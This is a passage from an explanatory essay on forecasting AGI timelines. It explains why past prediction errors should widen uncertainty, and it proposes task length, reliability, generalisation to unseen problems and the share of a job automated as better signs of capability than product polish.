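So past errors are a good reason to raise predictions of next year's test scores, a much weaker reason to move a date for AGI, and an excellent reason to widen the range around that date. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) reached a similar view in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, after studying five well-known cases. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

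### Telling polish from capability

A company can give its assistant a warmer voice, faster replies or a better-designed app without making it more capable. Users often notice these improvements first, but they are about equally likely whether AGI is near or far. Four things are better guides to changes in capability.

Task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need, is the easiest to check. If a video shows an AI building a website in a minute and the job would take a skilled person two hours, the video is no reason to change a forecast made since 2025, when AI could already do many tasks of that length. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners with long timelines reconsider them once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, not just the week-long tasks of late 2026.

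Reliability is much harder to see in a demonstration. Suppose an assistant processes 100 invoices a day. At 80 per cent reliability, about twenty are wrong and nobody knows which, so someone has to check them all. At 99.9 per cent, there is about one mistake every ten days. One successful demonstration is weak evidence of which assistant you have, because it is only 1.25 times as likely with the better one. Ten successes in a row are about nine times as likely with the better one.

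A system should also be able to solve problems it hasn't seen. Sarma and colleagues report that test questions often leak into training data, and recommend secret tests or tests that change every month. Users can do something similar by trying a problem from last week's work. If the assistant solves a famous puzzle but fails when the names and numbers change, it is probably repeating an answer from its training data.

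The share of a job that AI does without help is the closest of the four to what most people mean by AGI. Suppose an AI drafts reports that would take an analyst 30 of her 40 weekly hours. She spends 12 hours correcting them, so she saves 18. A year later, a new model's drafts look much the same, but she needs only 4 hours to correct them and saves 26. If she had expected that improvement to take five years unless AGI was close, it should change her forecast more than any launch she watched that year.
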